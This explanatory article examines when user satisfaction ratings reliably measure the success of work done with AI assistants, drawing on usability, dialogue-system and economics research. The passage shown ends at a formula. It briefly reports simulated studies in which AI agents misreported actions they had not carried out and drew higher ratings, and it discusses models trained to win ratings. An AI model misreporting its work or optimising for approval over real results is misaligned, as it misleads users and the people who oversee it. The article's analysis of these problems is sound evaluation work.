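# User satisfaction as a measure of success in work done with AI, and when it is reliable

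## What satisfaction and success mean in work done with AI

User satisfaction is how well the user feels an interaction with an AI assistant went. Companies record it as a thumbs-up, star rating or survey answer, and researchers sometimes infer it from what the user types next. People who build, study or use assistants often treat it as a measure of whether the work succeeded. This is reasonable only to the extent that users' satisfaction reflects what the work actually did, and users usually have to judge before they can find that out.

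In 2025, for example, Dana Yao, who runs a blog about travelling in Japan, and her husband used ChatGPT to plan a hike up Mount Misen, on the island of Itsukushima. According to the BBC article *AI is sending people to places that don't exist*, they explored the town of Miyajima without trouble and set off at 15:00, following the plan, to reach the summit in time for sunset. ChatGPT had said the last ropeway down was at 17:30, but the ropeway had already closed when they wanted to descend, and they were stuck at the top.

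If Yao had rated the session when ChatGPT finished the plan, she would have had good reason to rate it highly. The plan was specific and suited the occasion, and most of the day went as it should. But for the work to succeed, the times also had to be right, especially the one the couple could not do without. Planning by chat had to be less trouble than looking up the timetable, and it could not leave them less able to plan the next trip. Nobody else, such as ropeway staff or a friend waiting for them at dinner, should have had to deal with the consequences of a mistake. The result of the joint work is what it actually did for the user and for others, whether or not the user notices. At the end of the chat, Yao could judge quite well how much trouble the planning had been, but she could hardly judge whether the ropeway time was right.

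### The parts of success

The most obvious part of success is the quality of the output, or how well the plan, program or spreadsheet does its job. Fluency and detail are poor guides to quality. Great Walks, an Australian walking magazine, reports that two tourists in Peru spent a considerable sum travelling towards a nonexistent canyon that an AI system had described to them at length. When someone can score an output directly, the score is a task metric, such as the share of tests a program passes or an expert's mark on an essay.

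Interaction cost is the time, reading, writing and correcting that the work demands of the user. Two people can end up with equally good plans after very different amounts of labour. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured how different. They took sessions in which real users had worked with an AI agent on travel plans, data tables and summaries of research literature, and added 42 sessions of their own in which people made a chart with GPT-5.1. A language model scored each finished product against a rubric. For cost they counted tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text:

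C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

The agent's words count half in the token totals because people read faster than they write. Among sessions that produced travel plans in the top band of quality, totals ranged from 854 tokens to 60,324, about 70 times as many. A measure based only on the finished plan would give the sessions at both ends of that range the same rating.

Imai and colleagues combine quality and token use by converting each to standard deviations above or below the task average, then subtracting token use from quality. The conversion matters because the relationship between length and quality varies by task. Longer sessions tended to go with better literature summaries (a correlation of +0.55) and worse charts (−0.48). A flat penalty on long conversations would therefore mark down useful effort on summaries, while a flat reward would favor unproductive effort on charts.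 Tokens are also a rough measure of effort because they leave out the work of checking whether an answer is correct, which was the work that mattered in Yao's case.

Success also depends on what the user can do afterwards. A student who asks for the answer to an exercise may get a correct one immediately, with almost no effort, but learn nothing, which defeats the purpose of the exercise. Sometimes learning doesn't matter. For example, few people who ask an AI to read a foreign ropeway timetable want to become good at it themselves. But for an analyst who will have to maintain a spreadsheet after the chat ends, knowing how to do so can matter more than the quality of the first version.

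The work can also affect other people. The analyst's colleagues will make decisions from the spreadsheet without having seen the conversation, and a wrong formula may harm them far more than it harms the analyst. The person giving the rating often can't easily see these effects and may have little reason to look for them.

The same problem arises in work without AI. J. Richard Hackman, a psychologist who studied work teams, faced it when he had to define what makes a team effective. *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness* (Hackman, 1983) sets out three criteria. The team's output should meet the standards of the people who receive or review it. The way the team works should leave its members at least as capable of working together on the next task, since some groups produce something acceptable but damage their ability to work together in the process. And the experience should, on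 balance, satisfy the members' personal needs more than it frustrates them. In a later talk on the lecture site HSTalks, he changed the emphasis of the last criterion, asking whether the individuals had grown and learned. A person can easily have satisfaction or growth without the other.

Hackman's output criterion depends on someone's judgement of the work. He defended this by arguing that reliable objective measures exist for only a small proportion of teams in organisations, and that what happens to a team usually depends more on how others assess its work than on any objective index. He made an exception for clients whose judgement is suspect, such as those who compete with the team. His reasoning applies only partly to AI, because he was writing about groups of people inside organisations, where the client who judges the output is normally not one of the members who produced it. A person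 working with an assistant is both client and member, so a single rating has to cover the product, the experience of making it and perhaps the rater's own contribution, and no outsider checks any of them.

Engineers had also learned to separate satisfaction from success. The 1998 version of the international usability standard ISO 9241-11 treats how far users reach their goals, what resources they spend, and how acceptable they find the product as separate measures. In 1997, Walker and colleagues proposed a framework called *PARADISE* for spoken dialogue systems, such as the telephone agents that read out train times. It scores an agent by its success at the task, minus penalties for poor or inefficient dialogue. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) explains that designers set the weights statistically, by finding the combination of task success, dialogue quality and efficiency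 that best predicts user satisfaction. Satisfaction is then the final measure, and a long dialogue is bad to the extent that users mind it. Imai and colleagues build on PARADISE but keep user ratings out of their definition of success, so that they can test whether the ratings agree with it. Much of the argument over satisfaction is about whether it should determine what counts as success or be compared with a separate measure of success.

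### Satisfaction and the things studies put in its place

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), a study of how to detect unhappy users from what they type, points out that satisfaction depends on whether the exchange met the user's needs, goals or preferences. It therefore takes more than a pleasant tone. What satisfies users also varies with the task. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016) had people use voice assistants for several kinds of errand. Satisfaction with a phone call depended heavily on whether the call went through, while the key factor in planning a night out was the effort involved. They also could not reduce satisfaction with a whole task to satisfaction with its individual exchanges.

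Several other judgements lie close to satisfaction, and a survey can easily ask for one while its report discusses another:

- Preference between two answers: "Which of these two itineraries is better?" A user can pick one and have no use for either.
- Trust: a survey in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on people who look for health information, asks how far they agree that "I can always rely on them in a tough health situation".
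- Confidence: "How sure are you that the last ropeway leaves at 17:30?"
- Estimated speed: "How much time did the assistant save you?" The answer compares a session that took place with one that never did.
- Continued use: "Will you plan your next trip this way?" Price, habit or an employer's choice of software may decide this whatever the user felt.

Some researchers use separate questions for satisfaction, trust and other judgments. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), 299 American users considered certain faults in a chatbot and answered separately whether each would lower their trust and whether it would make them use the chatbot less. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a small study of people repairing database queries, reports a median rating of 6 for satisfaction and for trust, and of 5 for understanding and for confidence in making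 a similar fix alone. The one-point gap is weak evidence, especially since the confidence is self-reported, but a satisfaction question alone would not have shown it.

Other studies merge the questions or have someone other than the user answer them. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), on assistants that look up documents before answering, describes user satisfaction as a combination of elements such as trust, perceived usefulness and expertise, because they correlate heavily. Combining them may be harmless when they all rise together, but it hides cases where a user enjoys an assistant but no longer believes it. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports "human satisfaction" scores that a language model assigned after reading the conversations. Manual reviewers agreed with the model in over 87% of cases, but they were also reading transcripts. Their agreement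 shows that the reviewers and the model interpret the same text similarly, but it doesn't establish what the users felt.

The choice of question can change the finding. Imai and colleagues checked whether people give lower ratings to sessions that take more time and effort when quality is equal. Satisfaction fell as time and effort rose (a correlation of −0.24), but confidence in the output increased (+0.41), perhaps because people came to believe in what they had worked hard on. The satisfaction figure comes from 184 sessions on three tasks and the confidence figure from only the 42 chart sessions, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the contrast. Even so, a team that asked about confidence and reported the answers as satisfaction could easily get the effect of long sessions backwards.

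### Proxies, error and bias

A proxy is something people measure because what they want to know is hard or slow to observe. When a company uses ratings to learn whether its assistant helps people, satisfaction is a proxy for the result. It is valid for a given purpose to the extent that differences in ratings follow differences in results across the cases the company wants to compare, so the same rating can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. In the 184 sessions just mentioned, satisfaction was weakly related to interaction cost (−0.22 before adjusting for quality) and almost unrelated to the rubric score of the finished work (+0.03). Those users' ratings were therefore a weak indicator of how laborious the session had been and a nearly useless one of how good the product was, as measured by the rubric.

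A task metric is usually a proxy too, since a program can pass every test and still not do what the user needs. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), which compared versions of a coding agent by user satisfaction, found that human ratings do not always correlate with benchmark scores. When the two disagree, that alone does not show which is wrong.

A proxy can miss in two ways, and the difference decides whether more data will help. Put results on the same scale as ratings and write

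rating = result + b + e

Here *e* is random error. One user is in a bad mood, another clicks four stars when she meant five, and over many users these errors cancel out. If they typically amount to one point on a five-point scale, the average of 100 independent ratings will be off by about a tenth of a point, and the average of 10,000 by about a hundredth. The term *b* is bias, which pushes everyone's ratings in the same direction, so collecting more ratings doesn't reduce it. If ChatGPT gives every visitor to Mount Misen the same wrong ropeway time in the same assured tone, and they all rate the plan before they climb, the average of 10,000 ratings will be precise but too high.

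Bias does little harm in a comparison if it is the same on both sides. Suppose instead that one assistant's work deserves 3.4 and its polished manner adds 0.6, while a plainer one deserves 3.7 and gains 0.1. Users will rate the first at 4.0 and the second at 3.8, and anyone choosing by ratings will choose the worse assistant. (The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is extreme.)

A rating is not necessarily valid just because people stand by it. In *Rethinking Leadership, or Team Leaders Are Not Music Directors*, Hackman observed that people who attend well-run courses on team leadership love them, and still report weeks or months later that the courses helped enormously. But evidence that their teams then perform better is hard to find. Hackman suspected, "perhaps too pessimistically", that there isn't any.

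Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. People under pressure to raise a number find ways to do so without improving what it was meant to measure. Training a model on user ratings applies this pressure directly, because the training adjusts the model to get higher ratings.

### Why people use it anyway

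Satisfaction ratings are cheap to collect. A click takes the user a second and costs the company almost nothing, whereas an expert who checks an itinerary line by line has to be paid. Ratings can also be collected for every kind of task, so a firm can compare trip planning, tax questions and wedding speeches on one scale, though people may mean different things by the scale from one task to the next. And ratings reflect things that capability tests leave out. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use chat assistants, found no statistically distinguishable difference in satisfaction among the top three consumer platforms, even though leaderboard positions kept changing. It suggests that once models are good enough, users may care more about interface, style, content policy and price. A survey can also miss a real difference, so the tie is weak evidence that the models were equally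 useful. The stronger claim that one overall judgement can add up many benefits nobody thought to measure needs a separate argument.

Often there is also no task metric to use instead of satisfaction. Code has tests, and experts can mark the answers to some medical questions. But whether a speech, a difficult letter or a plan for a night out is good depends largely on what the person wanted, so that person is the one to ask.

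## The case that satisfaction captures benefits no one measured

The user's own judgement can be worth having even when a task metric exists. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to help her write to a landlord who has kept her deposit. A lawyer could mark the letter on whether it cites the right rule and deadline, and that mark would matter a great deal, but it wouldn't cover the other things she got from the session. The letter took her ten minutes, when she had expected it to take an evening. It sounds like her, and it is firm without starting a quarrel with a man she may need a reference from. She also understands her position better.

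### The argument

Joint work of this kind has many benefits and costs, and a task metric records only the few that someone thought of in advance and found a way to score. The user experiences several of the others, such as how much effort she saved, how well the result fits her purpose, whether the explanation was clear and whether the assistant understood what she was after. When she rates the work overall, she also weighs these by how much they matter to her. A tenant who wants to avoid a quarrel with her landlord may be happy with a mild letter, while one who has moved abroad and never expects to see his landlord again may find the same letter too soft. An evaluator with a fixed rubric would have to learn each tenant's circumstances to make that adjustment, whereas the tenants make it unprompted. If all this holds, a rating contains information about the result that the metric lacks, including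 benefits that nobody thought to list.

A fixed checker's requirements can also differ from what the user wanted. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI models the same 74 web browser tasks and varied only who was asking. In one task, on a copy of a freelancing site, an older user asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The checker recorded a failure because no offer was sent, but the user gave 5 out of 5. In another task, a user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent proposed pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. This met three of the checker's four requirements, but the user gave it 2 out of 5.

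The users in this study were characters played by a language model, which also gave the ratings. The two cases therefore illustrate what a checker can miss, but they don't show how real people would have rated the work. The requested stops were at least fairly common, making up 11.2% of the cases in which a character's request scored below the original instruction.

### A numerical version

How much satisfaction adds depends on which benefits the user experiences and how noisy the rating is. A small model shows how. Let the result R be the sum of four independent parts, each with a variance of 1:

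R = B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄

For the tenant's letter, B₁ might be legal accuracy. The others might be effort saved, fit to purpose and clarity. The variances of independent quantities add, so R has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. A task metric that records B₁ perfectly has a covariance of 1 with R, so its correlation with R is 1/(1 × 2) = 0.50.

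Now suppose satisfaction reflects all four parts, plus noise from moods and careless clicks with a variance of 4, as large as that of the result itself. Satisfaction then has a covariance of 4 with R and a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.83, so the correlation is 4/(2 × 2.83) = 0.71. This is higher than the correlation between R and a perfect measurement of one part. The two correlations would be equal if the noise had a variance of 12, three times that of the result.

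But users rarely experience everything that matters. If satisfaction reflects only B₂ and B₃, with the same noise, its correlation with the result drops to 2/(2 × √6) = 0.41, and the metric is the better single measure. Using both is better still, because they now reflect different parts of the result. The two measures are independent, so their squared correlations add up (0.25 + 0.17 = 0.42), and the best combination has a correlation of √0.42 = 0.65 with the result.

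| Parts of the result that satisfaction reflects | Satisfaction alone | Best combination with the metric |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Two, neither of them measured | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Two, one of them measured | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Only the measured one | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The metric alone gives 0.50, so the rating adds nothing in the bottom row. Satisfaction helps most when it captures what the metric omits. Ratings are commonly checked by whether they agree with a benchmark or an expert's mark. In the model, a team that chose its survey question this way would pick one that adds nothing, because satisfaction agrees most with the metric in the bottom row (a correlation of 0.45) and not at all in the second row, where it raises the best combination from 0.50 to 0.65.

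Low agreement between satisfaction and a metric doesn't prove hidden value either, because pure noise would also fail to agree with the metric. To distinguish hidden value from noise, one has to show that satisfaction is related to something else that matters. The ratings in Imai and colleagues' study partly fit this pattern, since they were almost unrelated to the quality of the product but fell as sessions took more effort.

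The model's assumptions favour satisfaction in one respect, because benefits often come together. An assistant that gets the law right, for example, may also explain it clearly. If every pair of parts has a correlation of 0.5, satisfaction that reflects all four parts does only slightly better than the metric alone, at 0.85 against 0.79. Negative correlations hurt the metric more than they hurt satisfaction. With a correlation of −0.2 between every pair, the metric falls to 0.32, against 0.53 for satisfaction. A metric is therefore most likely to mislead where a better product requires more work from the user.

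Collecting more ratings reduces the noise but doesn't make satisfaction reflect parts of the result that it misses. Suppose a company compares many assistants and averages enough ratings of each to eliminate the noise. Satisfaction that reflects all four parts would then correlate perfectly with the result. If it reflects only B₂ and B₃, the correlation would be 0.71, or 0.87 when satisfaction is combined with the metric.

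An overall rating also lacks a breakdown. If the tenant gives two stars, the developer can't tell whether the letter was too soft or merely too long. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about ratings of whole conversations, which capture the overall experience but can't identify which of the assistant's replies caused it. This may not matter when choosing between two assistants, but it does when fixing one.

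### Whether a number for a feeling carries information

The model depends on people being able to turn a mixed experience into a meaningful number. Many economists have doubted that they can, because feelings have no unit of measurement. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested this in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, using about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for 20 to 34 years. People rated their satisfaction with their housing, partner, job and health, mostly on scales of 0 to 10 or 1 to 7. Kaiser and Oswald then looked at whether these people had moved home, separated, changed jobs or stayed in hospital a year later.

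For each event they compared an equation using the single satisfaction score for that area of life with one using a set of socioeconomic variables, including household income, employment status, firm size, education, marital status, number of children and region. The table gives the share of variation that each equation accounted for (adjusted R²), with satisfaction first.

| Event in the following year | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
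|---|---|---|---|
| Moving home | 0.091 vs 0.089 | 0.177 vs 0.173 | 0.195 vs 0.220 |
| Separating from a partner | 0.154 vs 0.151 | 0.192 vs 0.180 | 0.193 vs 0.191 |
| Changing jobs | 0.103 vs 0.090 | 0.044 vs 0.020 | 0.200 vs 0.186 |
| Staying in hospital | 0.135 vs 0.132 | 0.162 vs 0.165 | 0.127 vs 0.129 |

Satisfaction did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, mostly by very little. Both equations also included a separate baseline for each person, age and survey year. Much of each figure may come from those, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than their size. The gap was widest for jobs, where satisfaction was ahead by 0.013 to 0.024. Elsewhere its largest lead was 0.012, and it did clearly worse on moving home in Australia. Kaiser and Oswald concede that nine out of twelve is not a decisive margin, but they find it impressive that one "made-up" number can compete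 with the whole set.

The personal baselines also help the case because the equations compare each person's better years with that same person's worse years. The finding therefore doesn't depend on cheerful people who give high numbers and also tend to stay put. The relationship was close to a straight line over the part of the scale that most people used, so each step down went with roughly the same rise in the chance of leaving. Anyone who averages star ratings assumes something like this about the steps between stars.

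The socioeconomic variables were a rather weak benchmark, though. Income and number of children are poor indicators of whether a flat is damp, and the study had no consistent objective measures of health to include. A task metric directly measures the product, so a closer comparison would be between people's satisfaction with a flat and a surveyor's report on it. The study does establish that a felt judgement contains information about later behaviour that a fairly long list of facts about the person doesn't capture.

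### Letting satisfaction set the weights

If users weigh benefits by what matters to them, researchers should be able to infer those weights from their ratings. *PARADISE*, the 1997 framework for evaluating telephone agents, used this idea to address a problem in comparing two agents that gave out train times. Agent A asked the caller to confirm each item separately. Agent B included its guess in the next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?") and relied on the caller to object if it was wrong. Agent A made fewer mistakes, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers who compared the agents had no way to decide which difference mattered more.

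*PARADISE* scores a conversation as

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, each cᵢ is a cost such as the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings, and N converts each quantity to standard deviations from its average. Success is the share of items (cities, times) that the agent and the caller exchanged correctly, P(A), corrected for the share they would get right by chance, P(E):

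κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression on callers' answers to a satisfaction survey.

Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data on 16 callers, eight for each agent. Agent A had the higher average task success (0.83 against 0.66), but its callers spent 27 utterances on repairs, against about 10 for Agent B, and were less satisfied. The regression gave

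Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

and accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Agent B came out ahead, at 0.44 against −0.44, although even in the invented data the difference fell short of statistical significance. People sometimes cite figures like these as findings about what callers value, but they show only how the method turns ratings into weights. The paper itself warns against carrying weights over from one agent or task to another.

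*PARADISE* also acknowledges that κ gives the same credit to an agent that suggests a slow local train as to one that suggests an express. A caller would notice the difference, and her rating might reflect it. But the paper presents it as a benefit that designers, once they have the weights, can stop surveying callers and predict satisfaction from the measured factors. If they do, the express train's advantage no longer counts. The framework weights the measured factors by how much they matter to users, but a benefit no one measured can appear only in the part of satisfaction that the equation fails to predict.

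That part can be large with real users of current assistants. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, researchers had largely moved away from the framework by 2021 because chatbots had become too complex for it. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, revived it for programmers who used GitHub's Copilot to check whether a medical records system met privacy and security requirements. They started with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and 32 conversations, and removed predictors one at a time until only significant ones remained. Task success was the last one they removed. Among the remaining predictors, satisfaction was lower when replies were longer (a weight of −0.58) and when the assistant supplied information in more turns (−0.49), and higher when the assistant took more initiative (+0.42).

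With so few conversations, another sample could easily yield different predictors, and success may have mattered even though it didn't reach significance. But the final equation explains at most about 42% of the variation in satisfaction. The rest may reflect benefits that none of the 21 measures recorded, or it may reflect moods and misclicks. Regression on satisfaction can't separate the two because it doesn't measure the result of the work.

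### Holding task completion constant

Holding a task metric constant is a more direct way to find out whether people respond to something beyond it. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this in *PIPA* for planning agents, which are AI systems that carry out errands such as changing a flight. Benchmarks usually score these agents by the share of tasks they complete. Kim and colleagues thought this was a poor stand-in for satisfaction because the user goes through the entire process. They averaged task completion with four other scores: whether the agent's intermediate steps matched the request, how efficiently it used its tools, whether the information it offered was what the user needed, and whether it followed the service's rules.

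Sixteen graduate students read pairs of conversations and chose the one they found more satisfactory, or stated no preference. In the airline pairs, both agents completed 26% of tasks, but one had an average score of 0.64 and the other 0.56. The students tended to favour the agent with the higher average. The two agents differed most in how well the information they offered matched the user's needs (0.71 against 0.50), which a reader of the conversation can see. In the shopping pairs, both agents averaged 0.64 but completed 36% and 15% of tasks, and the students tended to favour the one that completed more. Completion is part of the average, so that agent must have scored lower on the rest of the process overall. The students therefore accepted a somewhat worse process for a better outcome.

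This is modest evidence for two steps of the argument, that people notice things task completion leaves out and that they weigh those things against completion. Each student judged six pairs, and the agents are now old. A language model played the customer in every conversation, and it strayed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations. The students were only reading the conversations, so they had nothing to lose if a flight change went wrong. The study also treats satisfaction as the goal, so it doesn't show that the process people preferred was better for the customer.

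### Objections

The same gap weakens the evidence from Kaiser and Oswald. Leaving a job shows that someone disliked it, but not that it was bad for them. A student may leave a demanding tutoring program for one that just gives her the answers. Her low satisfaction would correctly predict the switch, but she would be worse off for it. Economists distinguish "experienced utility" (how good something feels) from "decision utility" (what people's choices show they want). The surveys suggest that the two go together, but neither measures benefit.

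The best reply is that Kaiser and Oswald were testing an earlier step, whether the reported numbers follow feelings at all, and they used departures because nobody can inspect a feeling directly. The step from feeling to benefit needs its own support, and how much it needs depends on the benefit. If the tenant says that writing the letter with the assistant was exhausting, no later discovery will show that it was restful, because the strain was itself one of the drawbacks. Being understood is similar. But if she is satisfied that the letter cites the right deadline, she may be wrong. So her satisfaction is good evidence about some benefits and drawbacks but needs checking on others.

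Satisfaction also depends on what people are used to. They may rate a poor assistant highly if they have never used a better one, and may stop noticing what an excellent one does for them. Suppose satisfaction equals the result minus what the user expects, and expectations move halfway to the result each month. If an assistant improves by 2 points and stays better, satisfaction rises by 2 points in the first month, but the gain shrinks to 1 point in the second and 0.06 by the sixth. A company watching its ratings would conclude that the improvement had worn off, although the user is still getting all of the benefit.

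Evidence that unhappy people leave doesn't answer this objection. A family used to a damp house will report being satisfied and be less likely to move, so ratings would still predict departures. A fair comparison is a better answer because it reduces the effect of expectations. If a company randomly assigns users to the old and new assistants, both groups start with the same expectations on average, and their first-month ratings differ by the full 2 points. The company could also let the same people try both, so that those who have used only the clumsy one can compare it with the other. Some of what looks like adaptation is also real improvement. A user who learns how to phrase her requests spends less effort, and her higher satisfaction correctly reflects that. Long-run trends in ratings remain hard to interpret because lower effort and lower expectations both raise them.

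The hardest objection to meet is that satisfaction can't reflect what the user never perceives. In a modified version of the model, the user perceives three parts of the result, each with a variance of 1, but not a fourth, which has a variance of 9. The fourth might be a legal error that could make the tenant lose her whole claim. With the same noise as before, satisfaction based on the three perceived parts has a correlation of only 0.33 with the result. A direct measure of the hidden part alone would reach 0.87.

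Something like this seems to have happened to the programmers in the study by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues. They agreed with the assistant's assessments 91–94% of the time. The assistant scored 0.38 against the judgement of two experts for its verdicts on whether the system met a requirement, and 0.20 for finding the relevant code, where 1 is perfect. One participant strongly agreed with the assistant when it cited code for resetting passwords, although the requirement was about creating them.

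Showing users what the AI has done can reveal some hidden errors. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the simulated users initially believed that 56% of the failed actions had been carried out, but the figure fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. If users still can't see an error, an expert has to measure it. In the model, combining satisfaction with a direct measure of the hidden part raises the correlation from 0.87 to 0.93, so the rating still adds information, although the direct measure matters more. But an expert can measure the hidden part only if someone knows what to look for. Satisfaction can reflect an unexpected benefit if the user feels it, but neither measure will detect a harm that nobody expects and nobody feels.

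The problem is worse when whatever causes the harm also pleases the user. Among failed actions where the user hadn't asked for a stop, Li and colleagues found higher satisfaction when the agent misreported what it had done (3.47 against 3.13 out of 5). The raters were simulated, and the difference doesn't prove that the false reports caused the higher ratings. But if real users respond the same way, their satisfaction will rise as the result gets worse. Adding their ratings to a metric with any positive weight on the ratings would then make the combined measure worse than the metric alone.

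## Conditions under which satisfaction tracks results

How far to trust a rating depends on what the user knew when she gave it, what she stood to gain or lose from the work, and what shaped the AI's behavior. Six conditions cover most of this, each with a question that evaluators can usually try to answer before collecting ratings.

1. The user sees the result before rating it. Has she run the program, sent the letter or taken the trip yet?
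2. She can judge its quality. If the work were wrong, would she notice?
3. She bears most of its benefits and harms. Who else would lose if it were wrong?
4. She has learned from the outcomes of similar work. How often has she found out how work like this turned out?
5. She knows what would have happened without the AI. What would she have done instead, and how well would it have gone?
6. Nobody has shaped the AI to win ratings. Did the developer train it on users' ratings, or pick this version because users liked it?

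Few tasks meet all six. A failed condition rarely makes ratings worthless, but it limits which parts of the result they are informative about.

### Seeing the result and being able to judge it

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace the scheme to Phillip Nelson, who wrote about search and experience goods in 1970. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before paying. They learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, only after buying or drinking them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatment, whose quality the buyer may never learn.

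AI output can be any of the three kinds of good. A birthday message is a search good, because the user can read it and decide whether she likes it. A recipe is an experience good. If she rates it before cooking it, she is rating how appetising it sounds, and she may change her mind once she eats the dish. That rating fails the first condition, but asking her after the meal fixes the problem.

Asking users later doesn't help with a credence good. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a garage that changes a car's brake shoes too early. The new ones work as they would have if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver never finds out that she paid for nothing. Bad outcomes can be uninformative too. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed something. The same problem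 arises with code. Suppose an AI assistant rewrites 400 lines to fix a fault in one of them. The program runs, and a user who can't read code will be as pleased as if the assistant had changed only that line, although she now has 400 unfamiliar lines to maintain.

These categories apply to a particular feature of the work and a particular user. Anyone can find out whether a recipe tastes good by eating it, but most cooks can't tell whether it is safe for a guest with kidney disease. A tax lawyer can judge an answer about deductible expenses on sight, whereas her client has to take it on trust. The second question on the list therefore needs a separate answer for each feature of the work that matters.

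Users may not gradually desert an assistant that gives bad advice, so its popularity over several months may not make up for what single ratings miss. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled a competitive market in which customers can't assess the service they need, either before or after buying it, and found that no equilibrium was free of fraud. The lesson applies even to an AI that intends no fraud, because customers can only leave over faults they can detect.

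### Satisfaction and performance in usability tests

Usability researchers have studied how closely people's satisfaction tracks their performance across many products, and two of the main comparisons seem to disagree. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, obtained the raw data of 73 published studies, on subjects ranging from pointing devices to drafting privacy rules. On average, satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.16 with effectiveness (such as accuracy or completing the task) and 0.20 with efficiency (mostly speed). Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, collected 90 usability tests from 1983 to 2008, mostly of commercial products, with 2,286 users. In their data, the correlation between satisfaction with a task and completing it was 0.51. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that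 the two measures have in common, which is under 3% for 0.16 but 26% for 0.51.

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers asked users to rate. The 0.51 is for ratings that users gave straight after each task. In many tests, users rated the product once at the end of a session of about ten tasks, sometimes in addition to rating each task, and those final ratings were much less closely related to how they had done. The table compares the two kinds of rating after averaging each user's figures over all her tasks.

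| Correlation of satisfaction with | Rated after each task | Rated once, after the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the tasks | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Time taken | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Number of errors | −0.45 | −0.16 |

Both groups had been through the tasks before rating them, so seeing the result can't explain the difference. A single rating covers several successes and failures, and the user's general impression of the product has more room to influence it. The columns come from partly different sets of tests, which may account for some of the gap. Still, the pattern is a reason to ask users of an AI about one finished piece of work instead of about the assistant in general.

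The tasks also differed. Most of those in Sauro and Lewis's tests had a definite end, such as creating an expense report or putting paper in a printer, so people could generally tell whether they had succeeded. Hornbæk and Law's studies included editing code and writing essays, where a user may feel she has finished without having done the work well. Hornbæk and Law found that task complexity did not in itself affect the correlations, but that the correlations were weaker when the measure of performance was more demanding, such as the quality of the finished work. This matters for AI assistants because people often use them for work that is easy to finish but hard to do well.

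Six of the 73 studies also asked people how accurate they had been. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.22 with their actual accuracy, which Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish from zero. Six studies are too few to rule out a useful relationship, and the individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.80. This means people judged their accuracy quite well on some tasks, while on others their judgments had a weak negative correlation with it.

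Even a weak correlation can help someone choose between two products. In the studies that recorded which interface people preferred, error rates were about 13% with the preferred one and 18% with the other. Anyone who chose by preference would usually have chosen the more accurate interface, but could have learned little from the preferences about how well any particular user had done.

### Bearing the consequences and learning from them

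A user can see the result and judge it correctly but still leave out its effects on other people. Suppose a manager has an AI turn her three bullet points into a six-page memo. She is right that it reads well and took her two minutes. Twelve colleagues then spend fifteen minutes each reading it, three hours in total. Her satisfaction accurately reflects how the memo affected her. The remedy is to ask the readers too, and to give their answers more weight the more the memo affects them.

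The fourth condition comes from psychology. Researchers in Daniel Kahneman's tradition emphasised the errors and biases of intuition, while those in Gary Klein's studied how experienced people make decisions at work and viewed intuition more favourably. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to find the boundary between intuitive skill and overconfidence, and concluded that it depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

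Kahneman and Klein were writing about professionals, but a user who gives an answer four stars is also making an intuitive judgement. If she has cooked from an AI's recipes every evening for a month, she has had about thirty chances to learn to recognise a good recipe by reading it. She may notice at once that a recipe has too much salt. This experience partly makes up for not having seen the latest result, so even a rating she gives before dinner is some evidence of how the meal will turn out.

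A user who asks an AI where to invest her pension has little opportunity to learn to judge its advice, because she will make that choice only a few times in her life. Investment returns are also hard to predict. A sensible fund can do badly for ten years while a reckless one does well. More feedback would help with the first problem but not much with the second. An update to the AI can also undo some of what a user has learned, because the new version may make different mistakes in equally confident prose.

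### Knowing what the AI added

Satisfaction usually concerns how things turned out. Someone deciding whether to pay for an AI needs to know how much better they turned out than they would have otherwise:

gain = result with the AI − result without it

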